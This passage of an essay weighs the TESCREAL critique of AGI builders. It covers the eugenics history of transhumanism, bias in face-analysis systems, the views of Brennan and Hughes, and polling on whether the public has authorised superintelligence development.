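4. The eugenicists' prejudices therefore survive in that effort. It produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "benefiting humanity" helps the builders to evade accountability.

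There is good evidence for a historical link to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The University of Fribourg calls him both an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropian list a message that used a racial slur and asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for it in 2023. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids".

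But Huxley was only one influence on transhumanism. Hughes traces the movement back to Enlightenment thinkers such as Condorcet, and says today's transhumanists look mainly to the Marxist geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who rejected the authoritarianism of the eugenicists. Hughes adds that almost all transhumanists oppose state control over who has children. This is an important difference from eugenics, whose worst crimes included forced sterilisation. It doesn't fully answer Gebru and Torres, though, because people who choose freely can still rank one another by intelligence.

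### From origins to effects

The argument is weakest where it attributes the harm AI systems do to their builders' ideology. An AI trained on text from the internet will pick up prejudices from that text, whatever its makers believe. Gebru's own earlier research illustrates this. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and for no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Building these narrow products didn't require a theory of the Singularity, and unrepresentative data and careless testing are enough to explain their errors.

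The ideology explains the choice of goal much better. Several founders of AGI companies learned of the idea through the movement, and Thiel's money helped them start. Globaia notes in a digest of the paper that the claim concerns the ideologies behind the race to AGI, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection. The claim is reasonable as an account of how the race began, but it explains less about why the race continues, since a company can now pursue AGI simply for profit.

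Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on their historical claims. According to the abstract posted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they hold that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but can't properly test an undefined one such as AGI. Engineers can check whether a program recommends the right dose of insulin. But nobody can list every task for a machine that is supposed to do anything, so nobody can test it on all of them. This is a strong objection to any promise that AGI will be safe.

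Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, concentrates on what rich people get from these ideas. In *More Everything Forever*, he argues that visions of superintelligence, immortality and space settlement reduce social problems to technical ones, make the endless growth of technology companies look like a moral duty, and promise escape from every limit, including death. This is a convincing account of why billionaires like the ideas, and a belief that suits its holder so well deserves extra scrutiny. But Becker also regards the danger from superintelligence as imaginary, which he has to show with evidence about AI. Rapid progress since his book came out has made that harder.

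Funders don't reliably control what an organisation does either. Thiel was the main backer of an institute that now campaigns to stop the technology he invests in. *The Washington Post* reported that in a private lecture in September 2025 he said the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples.

### Shared premises and bitter disagreements

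The writer Ozy Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label is useful up to a point. Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, compares Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both believe that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while Andreessen thinks delay kills people.

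Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some premises as followers of a single creed. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on that question than Andreessen is. Gebru and Torres could reply that people who disagree about policy can still share a harmful assumption, such as the idea that a few experts should steer humanity. They would then have to criticise that assumption directly, because grouping opponents under one name doesn't show what is wrong with any of their views.

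Although Hughes is one of the movement's harshest critics on inequality, he also rejects the thesis. He and Eli Sennesh have called it a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies.

The early mailing lists contain evidence for both sides. Other members backed Yudkowsky's 2001 protest against xenophobia on the Extropian list. But in the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that the discussion was making him sick to his stomach, and that after watching it for months he could see why people kept mistaking transhumanism for Social Darwinism. His answer was egalitarian, in that he rejected a permanent hierarchy of people and hoped everyone could reach an IQ of 180. But he assumed that everyone would want a higher score, which is part of the outlook that Gebru and Torres criticise.

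### A narrow group and a universal principle

Critics often conflate three questions: whether the group was representative, whether its principle covers everyone, and whether anyone authorised it to act. The Singularitarians weren't representative of humanity, but a narrow group can still state a universal principle. Thomas Jefferson owned slaves when he wrote that all men are created equal. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, later used those words against slaveholders, and in 1848 the women's convention at Seneca Falls rewrote them to include women. The origin of Jefferson's words didn't make them false, but for a long time it affected whom people in power applied them to.

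A narrow group may also misjudge what would benefit others. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56 percent of the AI experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. Among the experts, 63 percent of the men and 36 percent of the women expected this. Expertise alone can't explain the difference between the men and the women, so it matters which people at a company decide what counts as a benefit.

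Coherent extrapolated volition would count everyone's wishes equally, so its principle is about as universal as one for living humans can be. But that wouldn't give its designers permission to implement it.

### Whether anyone asked humanity

Nobody authorised the Singularitarians to act for humanity, and they didn't think they needed permission. Under their principle of Independence, each was expected to act without waiting for permission, even from other Singularitarians.

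Inventors seldom ask the public to vote on their work, and most people are glad that penicillin didn't require a vote. But society asks more of inventors whose work endangers others. A drug company needs the consent of the people in its trials and a regulator's approval before it can sell the drug. People building something that might kill everyone need much stronger authorization than their own good intentions.

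Recent surveys make it hard for builders to claim that the public silently agrees with them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on superhuman AI, asked 2,000 American adults about the technology in autumn 2025. Only 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development, while 64 percent said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Because the 64 percent includes both people who would accept a safe superintelligence and people who want none at all, the result supports making builders prove safety first more clearly than it supports a permanent ban.

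Pew, which doesn't campaign on AI, also found widespread unease in 2025, though it asked about AI in daily life, not superintelligence. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Across 25 countries, the medians were 34 percent more concerned and 16 percent more excited. American opinion doesn't represent every country's, since only 16 percent of South Koreans were mainly concerned.

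Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter hasn't agreed to the creation of a superintelligence, though AI companies might argue that the more than a billion people who now use their products show their approval by doing so.

Polls can't authorise anyone either. Respondents answer in seconds, often about something they have never considered, and bear no responsibility for the result. People who want a halt need authorisation too, since a long delay could lead to the deaths of many old and sick people. MIRI at least asks governments to agree to a halt by treaty, which would give it some public authority, although billions of people live under governments they can't vote out.
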